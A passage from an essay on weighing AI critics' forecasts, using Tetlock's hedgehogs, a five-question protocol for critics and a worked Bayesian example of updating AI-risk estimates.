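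A paradigm-level skeptic often resembles one of Tetlock's hedgehogs, since the skeptic by definition has a theory about what a whole approach lacks. So does someone who believes that more computing power will solve everything. Marcus has only sometimes forecast like a hedgehog. His forecasts of a wall came from his theory of symbols and failed, while his forecast of price wars came from an ordinary observation about competition and succeeded. Tetlock studied politics, not technology, so his findings are only a loose guide, but they suggest weighing each forecast by the reasoning behind it rather than giving the forecaster one overall grade.

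### What to ask a critic in advance

A risk forecaster who wants to learn from a critic could ask for five things in writing:

1. **The system.** Does the claim cover every neural network, or only language models without tools or further training? This prevents later arguments about whether a program or a memory feature counts.
2. **The test.** What exactly would show the ability or the fault, by what date, and who will judge?
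3. **A probability.** How likely is that result?
4. **A rival's probability.** How likely is it according to someone who holds the opposing theory?
5. **The step.** Does the claim concern reaching an ability, using it, failing or catching the failure, and how much would each result change the critic's estimate of the risk?

The third and fourth answers matter most because together they determine, before anyone knows the outcome, how much it should change the listener's beliefs. Suppose a critic gives a 10% chance that a language model will pass some test by the end of 2028, a rival gives 60%, and the listener considers their theories equally plausible. If a model passes, the odds become six to one in favor of the rival's theory, making it 86% likely. If none does, they become nine to four in favor of the critic's theory, making it 69% likely. If both had said 10%, the result would give the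 listener no reason to favor either theory, however impressive it looked.

The forecaster should then change only the step that the test bears on. If a passed test raises the chance that AI reaches a dangerous ability from 60% to 80%, and the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, an overall risk of 3% becomes 4%. A critic who had been wrong about the ability would keep whatever weight he had earned for his forecasts about reliability.

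The listener should make these changes without waiting for the critic to concede. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% called it complicated. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and a risk forecaster can use that answer even if neither side concedes.
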